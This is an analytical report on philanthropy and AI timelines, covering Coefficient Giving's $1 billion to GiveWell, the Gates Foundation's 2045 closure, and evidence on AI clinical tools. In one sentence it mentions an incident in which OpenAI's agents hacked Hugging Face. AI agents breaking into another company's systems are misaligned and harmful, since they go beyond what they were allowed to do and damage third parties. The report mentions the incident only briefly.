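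The second reason was progress in AI. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if the world navigates it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for global health giving. There is therefore more reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner if transformative AI becomes more likely or is expected earlier.

An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose a fund has $2 billion for health and would spend it evenly over 20 years, at $100 million a year, if AI were not a concern. Suppose also that the arrival of transformative AI would end the need for the fund, that returns to each year's spending are logarithmic, and that savings earn nothing. The best plan then spends, in year t:

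x_t = $2 billion × w_t / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_20)

Here w_t is the chance that the need still exists in year t. The table shows the best spending in the first year.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | If it would arrive after year 10 | If it would arrive after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $118 million | $129 million |
| 60% | $143 million | $182 million |

Doubling the probability raises current spending because money held for later years is more likely to come too late. An earlier date also raises it because more of the 20 years are at risk. Returns in global health probably diminish more slowly than this example assumes. The bottom right figure becomes $317 million if η is 0.375, Open Philanthropy's old estimate. That is still only about three times the amount in the plan without AI, whereas the actual allocation to GiveWell rose nearly sixfold. The example therefore supports Coefficient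 Giving's decision to rank AI second.

The argument is weaker if AI is slow to help poor countries, and it takes the size of the health budget as given. Shorter timelines also strengthen the case for funding AI safety, so they are not necessarily a reason to give health a larger share of the total budget. Coefficient Giving says the implications for its health work are "more nuanced", and it has asked for proposals on global health in an era of transformative AI.

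Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, who wrote the July announcement, have different AI timelines, though they did not state them there. They still agreed on $1 billion, which suggests that the decision does not depend on a particular timeline.

The third reason was that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving now defers to that preference more than it used to. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz plan to give away nearly all of their wealth within their lifetimes. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna regrets that Coefficient Giving was slow to act on lead poisoning, which it identified as a possible cause to fund in 2019, while it waited for more data. She also says that AI has come to feel urgent to her, but global health feels no less urgent than before.

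AI also affects the first reason, through the stock market. Coefficient Giving said in July that much of the expected money depended on "some extremely volatile assets", which it did not name. In September, Berger estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since done so. Someone who thinks transformative AI is decades away could fully accept this reason if they expect the owners of AI companies to become rich and give generously soon.

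Some readers wondered whether cuts to US foreign aid were the real explanation for the increase. Coefficient Giving did not list the cuts among its reasons in July, though Berger had written in March that shrinking government aid was creating more good opportunities for donors. By July 2026, GiveWell had made around $50 million in grants that year to directly address urgent needs left by the cuts. That is a small part of the increase, but the cuts have also affected many other programs GiveWell funds.

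Funding GiveWell was also more convenient. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, totaling $157 million, or less than $800,000 each on average. At that size, the extra $825 million for GiveWell would have taken over 1,000 grants. Instead, Coefficient Giving made one decision and left the grant research to GiveWell. GiveWell's programs mostly deliver health care directly, so they can grow more easily than research or advocacy. The split between health and AI therefore depends partly on which side can use money quickly, and it may not reflect a forecast about AI.

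### What the lower bar means

In July, Coefficient Giving also halved its cost-effectiveness bar for global health and wellbeing, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x the value of giving $1 to someone earning $50,000 a year. It values a healthy year of life at $100,000, so at 1,000x it will pay up to $100 for one. It values a 1% raise for a year at $500 whatever the person earns, so a program that raises incomes can qualify by giving two people that raise for each dollar spent.

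| Date | Bar | Most it will pay for a healthy year | Allocation to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 1,100x–1,200x | $83–$91 | $350 million |
| October 2023 | slightly over 2,000x | about $50 | $100 million a year |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | about $50 | $175 million |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | about $100 | $1 billion |

GiveWell's unit is based on cash transfers instead. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving calculated that 9x in GiveWell's units was worth about 2,000x in its own, so the new bar of 1,000x is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell lowered its bar this year from 8x to 6x, or from about 1,800x to 1,300x on Coefficient Giving's scale. Before these changes, a grant that just met GiveWell's bar did slightly less good per dollar than one that just met the bar for Coefficient Giving's other health work. At the new bars it does about a third more,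 which is a reason to send GiveWell more money.

Coefficient Giving expects the $1 billion to bring the two bars closer together. If GiveWell does not lower its bar again, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or moving more of its health budget to GiveWell.

This comparison depends on the conversion, which Coefficient Giving revised in 2025. Part of the conversion corrects for GiveWell's greater skepticism about evidence. Coefficient Giving raised that correction from 1.18 to 1.6, giving equal weight to its own researchers' views and GiveWell's. It also values health benefits 25% more highly, relative to income, than GiveWell does, and it had increased its estimate of health's share of GiveWell's benefits from 50% to 77%. Together, these changes produce the 44% gain for GiveWell's grants mentioned earlier:

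(1.6 / 1.18) × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) / (1 + 0.25 × 0.50) ≈ 1.44

With the old conversion, 1,000x would have been about 6.5x in GiveWell's units, so GiveWell's 6x bar would have been a little lower than Coefficient Giving's. The comparison would have given no reason to increase the allocation, though the other reasons, such as the ease of giving through GiveWell, would have remained. The argument that the bars are equal depends on a correction that Coefficient Giving has already changed substantially once, and GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons.

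Returns to GiveWell's grants diminish slowly, so a change in the funding bar affects GiveWell's allocation much more than it affects spending on research or advocacy. This helps explain both the 2023 cut and the size of this year's increase.

### How the AI budget hedges across timelines

For its AI work, Coefficient Giving puts the two main reasons for spending faster in the opposite order, with timelines first and future donors second. In September, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that they and many experts now expected transformative AI sooner than before, possibly within a few years. The evidence was rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI systems that write software on their own, the revenue growth of leading AI companies and daily experience of using AI. According to the same post, most of the AI work would be worth doing even if timelines were long.

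Claire Zabel leads a team, created in 2025, that works out what Coefficient Giving should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. In March she was still hiring and sorting through possible projects. The other AI teams each cover a theme, such as technical safety research or policy, and hedge across different timelines.

This year's grants show that a single theme can include bets on both short and long timelines. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will research alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Mathematicians who change fields may need a few years to produce useful results, so the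 institute is more valuable if timelines are not very short. Epoch AI's work tracking AI progress should be useful now and remain useful if advanced AI takes longer to arrive.

Coefficient Giving has not said how much of its AI budget goes to Zabel's projects, so outsiders cannot check whether the split fits a particular forecast. Three of the people there who thought most about timelines, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025. In March, Berger described rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for the year. He wrote that outside groups could do the broad research, but that a large gap remained between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money.

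AI giving has grown faster this year than Berger suggested it might in his March letter. In August, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. Part of the growth comes from larger grants. Of all the grants over $20 million it has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks, most were made this year. It has also simplified approval, and a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation.

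Deciding faster makes sense if timelines are short, because money that arrives after the critical period does little good. But faster decisions get less scrutiny, which matters more if AI takes decades, because a badly chosen organization could then spend years competing with better ones for staff. Coefficient Giving says it still turns down many good proposals and that staff time is the main limit on its work.

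### What could go wrong

The expected money may never arrive. The total is the product of the three uncertain numbers from the previous section (asset values, the share given away soon, and health's share of that). If each were half of what Coefficient Giving expects, only an eighth of the money would arrive. In September, Coefficient Giving said it thought the total was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

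Even odds of new donors would not justify the lower bar by themselves. Suppose the bar would return to 2,000x without new donors and fall to 500x with them. Compared with a dollar spent now at 1,000x, a dollar saved for later would do twice as much good without new donors and half as much with them. Spending now is therefore better only if the chance of new donors is more than two in three. The need to build up charities in advance and the prospect of transformative AI both lower that threshold, while investment returns raise it.

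Coefficient Giving has misjudged other donors before. When it cut GiveWell's allocation in 2023, GiveWell (2023) said that it would need strong growth in donations to make up for the cut. GiveWell's median projection for 2024 was $421 million from other sources, but it raised $307 million.

So far, the evidence from 2026 points the other way. In July, Coefficient Giving called the $1 billion "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". In November, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, an average of $1.75 billion a year, according to Reid's post. Anthropic's shares had begun trading in the meantime, and the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

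Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that this money now makes independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on what those companies are worth. For example, Redwood Research helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a fall in AI share prices could shrink the budgets that pay for such work. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash would hit Good Ventures and the new donors at the same time. Another person Chen consulted suggested that funding might be much less valuable after a crash anyway, presumably because AI progress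 would have slowed.

Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October it said it would donate any equity it receives from them to the Against Malaria Foundation, to avoid a conflict of interest in its AI policy work. The commitment does not cover any AI shares its donors own separately, which are probably a much larger part of the financial exposure to AI.

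### How others reacted to the $1 billion

People who work for or donate to charities of the kind GiveWell supports mostly welcomed the money but had doubts about its side effects. The founder of a fund for mid-sized health charities argued that people giving thousands of dollars should carry on as before, while those giving millions should help build other organizations that could use the coming money. He would benefit if donors took this advice. He also pointed out that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, the two largest funders in their field, now depended on the same volatile source of money.

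Others disagreed about whether GiveWell could spend so much. Many donors had assumed it would run out of good grants at $500–600 million this year. A GiveWell employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that GiveWell had roughly doubled its planned spending once it expected more money, so there was no reason to think $1 billion was the limit either. The fund's founder answered that GiveWell had granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and he expected the same in 2026.

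GiveWell funds a charity that adds iron to flour to reduce anemia. The charity's head worried that pressure to move money quickly would favor large international organizations over small, experimental ones, and that careful monitoring would suffer. Blood tests can take up to a year to show whether the added iron is working.

Coefficient Giving partly accepts this criticism. It agrees that an extra dollar to GiveWell will do less good than in recent years and that some donors could reasonably give elsewhere, but it thinks the case for giving to GiveWell now remains strong. It also wants global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself. In September it offered to seed new funds, each led by one person responsible for solving a particular problem, with up to $10 million to develop an idea and $10–50 million or more to start operating. It will favor funds that could eventually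 raise at least $100 million from other donors, though this will reduce reliance on Coefficient Giving only if those donors contribute.

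## Did AI drive the Gates Foundation's decision to close by 2045?

AI probably played a small part. When Bill Gates explained the decision, he described AI as one of several new tools that would help the foundation reach its health goals. The foundation also plans to spend its money much more slowly than a funder would if it feared that transformative AI would soon make that money useless. Gates has since become far more worried about AI, but he published his main warning 15 months after announcing the closure.

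Gates announced the closure on 8 May 2025 in an essay, *My new deadline*. The foundation would spend more than $200 billion over 20 years and close permanently on 31 December 2045. It already had an endowment of $77 billion, according to *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (Beaty, 2025). Gates promised to add 99% of his remaining fortune, then worth about $107 billion.

### The rule it replaced

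The foundation always planned to close eventually. Gates writes that its first charter, in 2000, called for it to close several decades after the founders' deaths. Accounts disagree about how many decades, mainly because the rule changed over time.

In November 2006, the foundation said it would spend everything within 50 years of the death of Bill or Melinda Gates, whichever came later. The Mail & Guardian's *Gates foundation won't live forever* (2006) quotes the statement. *Gates Foundation to Close Up 50 Years After Trustees' Deaths* (Robelen, 2006) counts from the death of the last of three trustees, the Gateses and Warren Buffett. The foundation's own wording is the better guide, but the difference is unlikely to affect the closing date because Buffett is 25 years older than Gates.

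By January 2024, the foundation planned to close 20 years after the later of its two founders' deaths, rather than 50. Chief executive Mark Suzman gave the new figure in an interview with Sloan (2024), in *Gates Foundation intends to spend its $67 billion endowment ‘down to zero’*. In its announcement, the Gates Foundation (2025) counted from Gates's death alone, perhaps because Melinda French Gates had left in 2024.

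The table shows when each rule would have closed the foundation if both founders lived to 85.

| Date | Rule | Latest closing year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | 50 years after the later founder's death | 2099 |
| January 2024 | 20 years after the later founder's death | 2069 |
| Early 2025 | 20 years after Gates's death | 2060 |
| May 2025 | Fixed date | 2045 |

On these assumptions, the 2025 decision brought the closure forward by 15 years. The earlier, less noticed change from 50 years to 20 had already brought it forward by 30.

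### The reasons Gates gave

Gates told Park (2025), in *Bill Gates Will Close Gates Foundation by 2045*, that he had discussed an earlier closure with Suzman and the board for two years and put it to the board in late 2024. Those talks began around 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. The timing is consistent with AI having some influence, but it is weak evidence because Gates was also approaching 70 and the foundation its 25th anniversary, and he says he timed the decision to those milestones. He also denies that he was responding to cuts in foreign aid, most of which came after he had gone to the board.

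As his first reason, Gates wrote that there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people. In an interview, Michigan Public's *Here's why Bill Gates is giving away most of his remaining fortune* (2025), he added that there would be plenty of rich people in the future. This is the smoothing argument in brief, though he did not say that AI would make those people rich.

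He also thought the foundation could reach its goals sooner than he had once expected. *The Gates Foundation will end in 2045* (Mikhail, 2025) reports that the foundation hopes to help eradicate polio and malaria, cut death rates from tuberculosis and AIDS by 90%, and halve child deaths from 5 million a year to under 2.5 million. Eradication is partly an exception to diminishing returns. The last cases are the most expensive to prevent, but preventing them ends both the disease and the cost of fighting it. If funders stop just short, the disease can spread again. A funder close to eradicating a disease therefore has good reason to concentrate its spending, whatever it believes about AI.

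Gates also had personal reasons. He quoted the industrialist Andrew Carnegie's line that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", and said he was determined that nobody would say he died rich. He also hopes to guide the foundation throughout its last 20 years. He will turn 90 two months before it closes, so his lifespan explains the choice of 2045 better than any AI forecast.

A fixed date also helps grantees and governments plan better than one that moves with each new forecast. Gates told Beaty that 20 years struck "the right balance" between giving as much as possible and giving people plenty of notice that the money would end. A funder that expected AI to upend its plans within a few years would struggle to promise 20 years of certainty.

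AI appears in the last reason, faster technology. Gates wrote that technology was advancing faster than ever, "especially with artificial intelligence on the rise". He told Park that AI would "supercharge" both the discovery of new health products and their delivery. But better tools could also be a reason to wait. If AI will make vaccines much cheaper to develop in 2035, a funder might do better to save its research money until then. Gates's argument works if the tools are arriving now and people will die without them while a funder waits, or if AI makes it realistic to finish a 40-year job in 20 years.

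Rapid technological change also weakens the case for the 2006 rule, under which trustees in the 2090s might have been spending the money on goals the founders set before smartphones were common. If AI could radically change medicine and work within a few decades, instructions written today are a poor guide for trustees that far ahead. This argument does not require short timelines, because it holds whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2055.

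When Gates discussed what could upset the plan, he talked about other donors. He told Beaty that the greatest uncertainty was how generous people would be toward global health, and he told Mikhail much the same.

### How fast the money goes out

Gates described the plan as doubling the foundation's giving, comparing the next 20 years with the first 25, when it gave away just over $100 billion. The annual budget has barely changed, rising from $8.6 billion in 2024 to $8.74 billion in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the board had approved a record $9 billion for this year, only 3% more than last year. Before Gates announced the closure, the foundation had already committed to reaching $9 billion in 2026, so his decision changed only the end of the spending schedule.

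Suzman said in February that the foundation plans to spend $9 billion a year for five years, regardless of what markets do, and then expects to increase the amount (Beaty, 2026, *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws*). That comes to $45 billion from 2026 through 2030, or 22.5% of the $200 billion. It would leave $155 billion for the following 15 years, an average of $10.3 billion a year. If inflation is 2.5%, the flat budget will buy about 9% less in 2030 than in 2026.

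Investment returns could leave even more for later. Suppose the $77 billion endowment and the $107 billion pledge are a single fund that earns 5% a year. After five years of spending $9 billion a year, it would hold about $185 billion, enough to spend almost $18 billion a year from 2031 through 2045. Total spending would be about $312 billion, with only 14% spent before 2031. Even with returns of 1% a year, the total would be about $205 billion, so the promise of "more than $200 billion" looks cautious.

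The current budget is about 5% of that combined $184 billion. US law requires foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, so the foundation would be spending roughly the legal minimum if all the money were already in the endowment. A permanent foundation could sustain that rate if its investments earned 5% a year after inflation. If they earned 3.5%, it could spend $6.4 billion a year.

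The next table shows how much of the money would go out before transformative AI arrives if the foundation spends $9 billion a year through 2030 and $10.3 billion a year after that. The first three rows use the constant hazards from earlier sections. The last row uses a forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which is for AGI rather than transformative AI.

| Timeline | Share of the $200 billion spent before AI arrives, on average |
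|---|---|
| Median 5 years away | 30% |
| Median 10 years away | 51% |
| Median 20 years away | 70% |
| Expert panel | 83% |

A funder that took the first row seriously, and thought its money would do little good after AI arrived, would not choose this schedule. If the health fund in the earlier example, which faced a 60% chance of AI after year 5, were scaled up to $200 billion, it would spend about $18 billion in the first year, twice the foundation's budget. A funder that ignored AI and spent evenly would spend $10 billion a year, slightly more than the foundation's starting budget.

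Gates could expect AI to arrive soon and still choose this schedule. He may think that health funding will still be useful afterward, which is plausible if AI is slow to reach poor countries. The foundation may also be unable to spend much faster without making worse grants. It is capping operating costs at about 14% of its budget and plans to cut up to 500 of its 2,375 positions by 2030. Those cuts leave more money for grants but could make it harder to spend faster if AI advanced suddenly.

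Keeping most of the money until after 2030 gives the foundation a large reserve, whether or not it planned this with AI in mind. If AI made drug discovery cheap in 2032, the foundation would still have well over $100 billion to test the new drugs, make them and get them to clinics. In a catastrophe, though, the unspent money might be useless.

### Does anything in the plan depend on when AI arrives?

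Suzman's February 2026 letter for the Gates Foundation sets three goals for 2045: to end preventable deaths of mothers and children, to free the next generation from deadly infectious diseases, and to help hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. Over 70% of the money goes to the first two, which are health goals. Suzman believes AI tools can revolutionize almost every field the foundation works in, but he does not base any of the goals on a date for transformative AI.

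The 2045 closing date still affects some of the foundation's work more than the rest. Gates told Park that about 35% of the foundation's first $100 billion went to creating low-cost health tools and another 35% to delivering them. If the same split continues, each will get about $70 billion of the next $200 billion. Delivery usually brings benefits quickly, as with bednets.

Creating new tools takes longer. The foundation is funding gene therapies meant to cure HIV and sickle cell disease for less than $100 a person, while existing sickle cell cures cost millions of dollars per case. In May 2025, Gates expected the research to take another eight to ten years at full speed, or until 2033 to 2035. Suzman writes that some new tools for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, may be a decade or more away.

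If AI can do most of the laboratory research by 2031, some of the foundation's current spending on it will have brought results only a few years sooner. Those years can matter a great deal, since HIV/AIDS killed 630,000 people in 2023. But a funder that expected such progress would probably move some money from early research to clinical trials, manufacturing and health workers, which AI may take longer to speed up. The expected date therefore affects the split between discovery and delivery, even if it does not change the total. Gates expects AI to help with both, which gives little guidance on how to divide the money.

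The foundation's work in American schools is even more exposed to AI. Suzman defends its focus on math by saying that students who pass Algebra 1 by ninth grade are much more likely to graduate, go to college and earn enough to support a family. A student who passes in 2028 would finish college around 2036, and by then past earnings may not reliably predict how much learning algebra helps someone earn.

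The plan also assumes that political support for aid will recover. Suzman expects the aid cuts to hurt global health for the next few years, but he hopes the United States will keep championing it over the medium and longer term. A foundation that expected transformative AI before 2030 would have less reason to wait for aid budgets to recover.

The programs that are closing early also don't seem to be making way for work on AI risks. The program to bring banking and digital payments to poor people will end in 2030, and Suzman expects it to have met its goal by then. A program to help Americans out of poverty, which began with a $460 million commitment in 2022, has already ended, and a partnership on AI tools for workers is continuing part of its work. Suzman told Beaty that the foundation was taking on no new priorities and was "actively narrowing" the ones it had. In 2025 he told Mikhail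 that the foundation had always tried to address "today's problems, not tomorrow's".

### How Gates became alarmed

Gates's public statements about AI have changed much more than the foundation's plan. In May 2025 he presented AI mainly as a reason for optimism, but by January 2026 he was more guarded. In his annual letter, according to GeekWire, he still expected a new era of "unprecedented progress" within a decade, but his greatest concern about AI was bioterrorism. He feared a small group could use open-source AI to design a weapon.

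The same letter contains one of Gates's few published hints about timing. He expected AI's effect on jobs to grow over the next five years and wanted governments to use 2026 to prepare "even if the transition takes longer than I expect" (quoted in Pringle 2026). He evidently expected some large change in employment fairly soon. That is not quite a forecast of transformative AI, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the next 20 years as normal.

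Gates's tone changed sharply on 26 August 2026. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), he argued that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". In *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026), he said the current course carried "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". His worries included job losses, cyberattacks, engineered diseases and weapons that kill without a human decision. *Notes on Bill Gates' AI manifesto* (Alexander, 2026) reports that he wanted new global institutions to manage the technology.

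Gates also said, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that he would raise AI and global health in every conversation with world leaders, and that these were the "only two issues" he would press on them. Fifteen months earlier, in May 2025, his main worry about the foundation's future had been whether other donors would stay generous.

He went further on 4 December in *My open letter to Congress about AI*. He called it "totally misleading" to compare AI with personal computers or the internet, and wrote that AI would soon be "substantially better than people at most tasks". *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) lists his proposals, including safety testing for powerful models, retraining for displaced workers and stronger defenses against biological threats. According to *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan,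 2026), Gates had always wanted technology to move as fast as possible, but he wrote that "my feelings are different" about AI.

Someone with this view could still run the foundation much as before. Gates asks governments to do most of the work, and he argues that only the federal government can respond to job losses on a large enough scale. He also thinks AI could greatly help poor people, and work on tools for clinics and farms makes that more likely. If AI harms workers or budgets in rich countries, aid may shrink further and the foundation's health programs may be needed even more.

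But a belief that governments must lead is only a partial reason for a funder to stay out. With a tenth of its budget, the Gates Foundation could nearly match what Coefficient Giving is committing this year to technical AI safety and related work. Its vaccine experience would also be useful against the engineered diseases Gates fears, though the infectious-disease goal in Suzman's letter is about polio, malaria, tuberculosis and HIV.

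The foundation's detailed plans predate Gates's August essay. January's budget increased funding for AI, vaccine development, polio, women's health and American education. The foundation has committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools, equal to about 6% of two years' spending, and that money is for using AI, not for reducing its risks. The foundation's endowment page still gives 31 December 2045 as the closing date. The board approved this year's budget in January, so early 2027 may be the first good chance to see whether Gates's alarm has changed what the foundation funds.

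## Does funding AI for health and development pay off whenever advanced AI arrives?

Tools that help today's patients are useful under most timelines, though early transformative AI could make them obsolete sooner. Most of the Gates Foundation's $1 billion is for tools like these, such as software that checks a nurse's diagnosis. A different kind of grant prepares health systems and economies for a world that AI has already transformed. For example, teaching a ministry how to speed up approval of AI-designed drugs achieves little if few such drugs appear or if they appear before the ministry is ready.

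Much less money has gone to preparation than to tools. Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for preparation this summer, or 1–3% of the Gates commitment.

### What the Gates Foundation is paying for

The Gates Foundation (2023) started small, picking nearly 50 health and development projects in August 2023 to try out large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It announced the $1 billion in September 2026, along with its annual Goalkeepers report. According to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), roughly 40% will go to education, 40% to health, 10% to agriculture and 10% to digital foundations such as datasets in neglected languages. Health therefore gets about $200 million a year. Some of that is for discovering drugs and vaccines, which may take a decade to help anyone, so even this budget includes some long-timeline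 bets. Bishop reports that Suzman expects the total to grow.

In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report*, Gates argues that companies left to themselves will design AI for the rich. He also admits that nobody, including him, knows exactly what the world will look like in five or ten years. His argument doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives, because a clinic that gets useful software three years sooner benefits from it for those three years.

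Horizon 1000 is one of the more concrete projects. In January 2026, the foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, with a goal of reaching 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, an average of $50,000 per clinic (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). The work begins in Rwanda, which has one health worker per 1,000 patients instead of the recommended four. Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) reported that Rwanda would try the tools in more than 50 clinics. In late July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the program as starting with a pilot there. Even if 50 clinics now use the tools, that is 5% of the target with about two years left.

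The foundation has also pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for a center in Rwanda that helps promising AI projects expand. Its *AI for Equity* page lists a $200 million partnership with the AI company Anthropic. In Nigeria, the foundation is working with the charitable arm of the phone company MTN on a platform for AI-assisted maternal care, according to *MTN Group Foundation and Gates Foundation launch first-of-its-kind Maternal Health Multiplier* (Whitehead, 2026).

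Language could limit all of these projects. More than 90% of the data used to train early language models came from English-language sources, and a mother describing a fever in Kinyarwanda may get a worse answer than one writing in English. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) describes a commitment by 60 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and several African research groups. They want an estimated 3.4 billion people to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to build openly licensed language data, measure progress, turn the data into working tools and protect speakers' privacy. Each signatory brings its own resources, and the group will spend the coming year deciding on its structure and governance.

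Under the shortest forecasts, advanced AI could arrive within five years. But language data doesn't depend on any one model, so developers could use recordings made in 2027 to train or test much better systems in 2030. The data would lose its value only if those systems could learn the languages well without it.

### Do the tools make patients healthier?

The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during the visit and gives a green, yellow or red alert about possible mistakes. Many of its users are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult.

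Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Shroff, 2025, *Kenya’s AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters*). Nearly all the study's researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. The result is encouraging, but fewer errors do not necessarily mean better health, because patients can recover despite an error or stay ill after correct treatment.

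In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The AI group's clinicians were spread differently across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the AI group had an estimated five or so fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show a benefit. A large benefit is unlikely at these clinics, but a small one is still possible.

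Even a small benefit could be worth the money, because the model cost only four cents per patient. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, preventing each one costs about $8 in model fees, excluding computers, training and support. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, which more than covers the fee. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so it had few failures to prevent. If the tool reduced the odds of failure by the same proportion in clinics where 10% of treatments fail, it would prevent about 21 failures per 1,000 patients. Nobody has yet shown that it would, and rural public clinics may lack the electronic records the tool reads.

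Reviewers found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would normally have missed. But a better model would not necessarily get clinicians to follow its advice. In a sample of 1,000 visits with red alerts, experts rated 92% of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of those visits and partly in another 57%.

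The trial also shows how slowly evidence arrives compared with AI progress. The tool used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and by the time the results came out in the summer of 2026, much stronger models were available. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. They report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays. A funder with short timelines may have to act without such a trial, because the model tested would probably be out of date before the results appeared.

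All of this concerns clinics, but half of the foundation's $1 billion is for education and agriculture. A trial in Nairobi clinics provides little evidence about whether an AI tutor can teach algebra or a chatbot can improve a maize harvest.

The wider field has little firm evidence either. Jacomassi's *AI for Health* summarizes a review of 258 organizations that Rethink Priorities carried out for Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Just under half appeared to use frontier AI, such as large language models, and only about a third of those worked in low- and middle-income countries. Another 94 advertised AI but seemed to use only basic machine learning. The newest tools had the weakest evidence, partly because they have had less time to build up a record.

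The reviewers also modeled six ways AI could improve health and found that serving more patients usually did more good than diagnosing each one slightly more accurately. This may help explain the Penda result. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without AI, so the tool gave clinicians no time to see extra patients. A tool that let a nurse safely treat 30 people a day instead of 20 might do more good, but only if the clinic had enough medicine and enough patients could afford to come.

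### Preparing for a transformed world

Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* that "the vast majority" of its health, science and growth work isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI. Program officer Deena Mousa wrote the request for proposals, which Arizona State University advertised in June (*Funding Opportunity*, 2026). The request excludes projects that simply use AI as a tool, which Coefficient Giving funds through its regular grants. It also excludes work on extinction and similar catastrophes, which the organization's AI safety program handles.

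The request sketches several possible futures, which could overlap. The table pairs each one with a suggested project that fits it.

| Possible future | What would then hold people back | Suggested project |
|---|---|---|
| AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years | Drug approval, and getting treatments to poor people | A new organization to plan access to AI-discovered drugs (over $1 million) |
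| AI speeds up drug design much more than testing | Clinical trials, regulators and factories | A report on which stages would become bottlenecks (under $100,000) |
| Explosive economic growth | Ways to distribute money, and political support for aid | A design study for a global body that shares AI's gains with the poor (over $1 million) |
| Poor countries lose a rung of the development ladder | Too few export jobs, and shrinking tax revenue | Research on how to raise taxes when wages shrink ($100,000–$1 million) |

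Poor countries could lose the chance to develop through exports. Automation gives companies less reason to move factories there, and AI could also do the call-center and software work that these countries sell abroad. A country with a young, growing population could then have many workers and few jobs for them. Its government would collect less tax from wages just as more people needed help. Coefficient Giving suggests placing a small team inside a government to redesign its cash transfers for such a shock.

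Another suggested project, for less than $100,000, is to study how cost-effectiveness models and grantmaking should change if transformative AI arrives. A funder might put more weight on health relative to income, or move money away from problems that AI is likely to solve soon. Neither GiveWell's published method nor the review it commissioned covers this, and the research would cost very little compared with the grants it could affect.

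Even at $30 million, this funding would be only about 1.4% of what Coefficient Giving is committing in 2026. The organization says it doesn't expect to determine which future will arrive, and it plans bets that suit different ones. These bets hedge against uncertainty about how AI will change the world more than about when. For example, tax research is worth most if wages collapse, while the value of drug-approval work depends on a burst of new medicines.

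Applications closed on 21 August, and larger proposals take longer to review, so it is too early to judge what the money has achieved. Grants last up to two years by default, so one that starts at the beginning of 2027 could run until the end of 2028. A government might then need another year or more to pass a law. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, some of this preparation will probably be too late.

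### What if transformative AI arrives in 3, 10 or 30 years?

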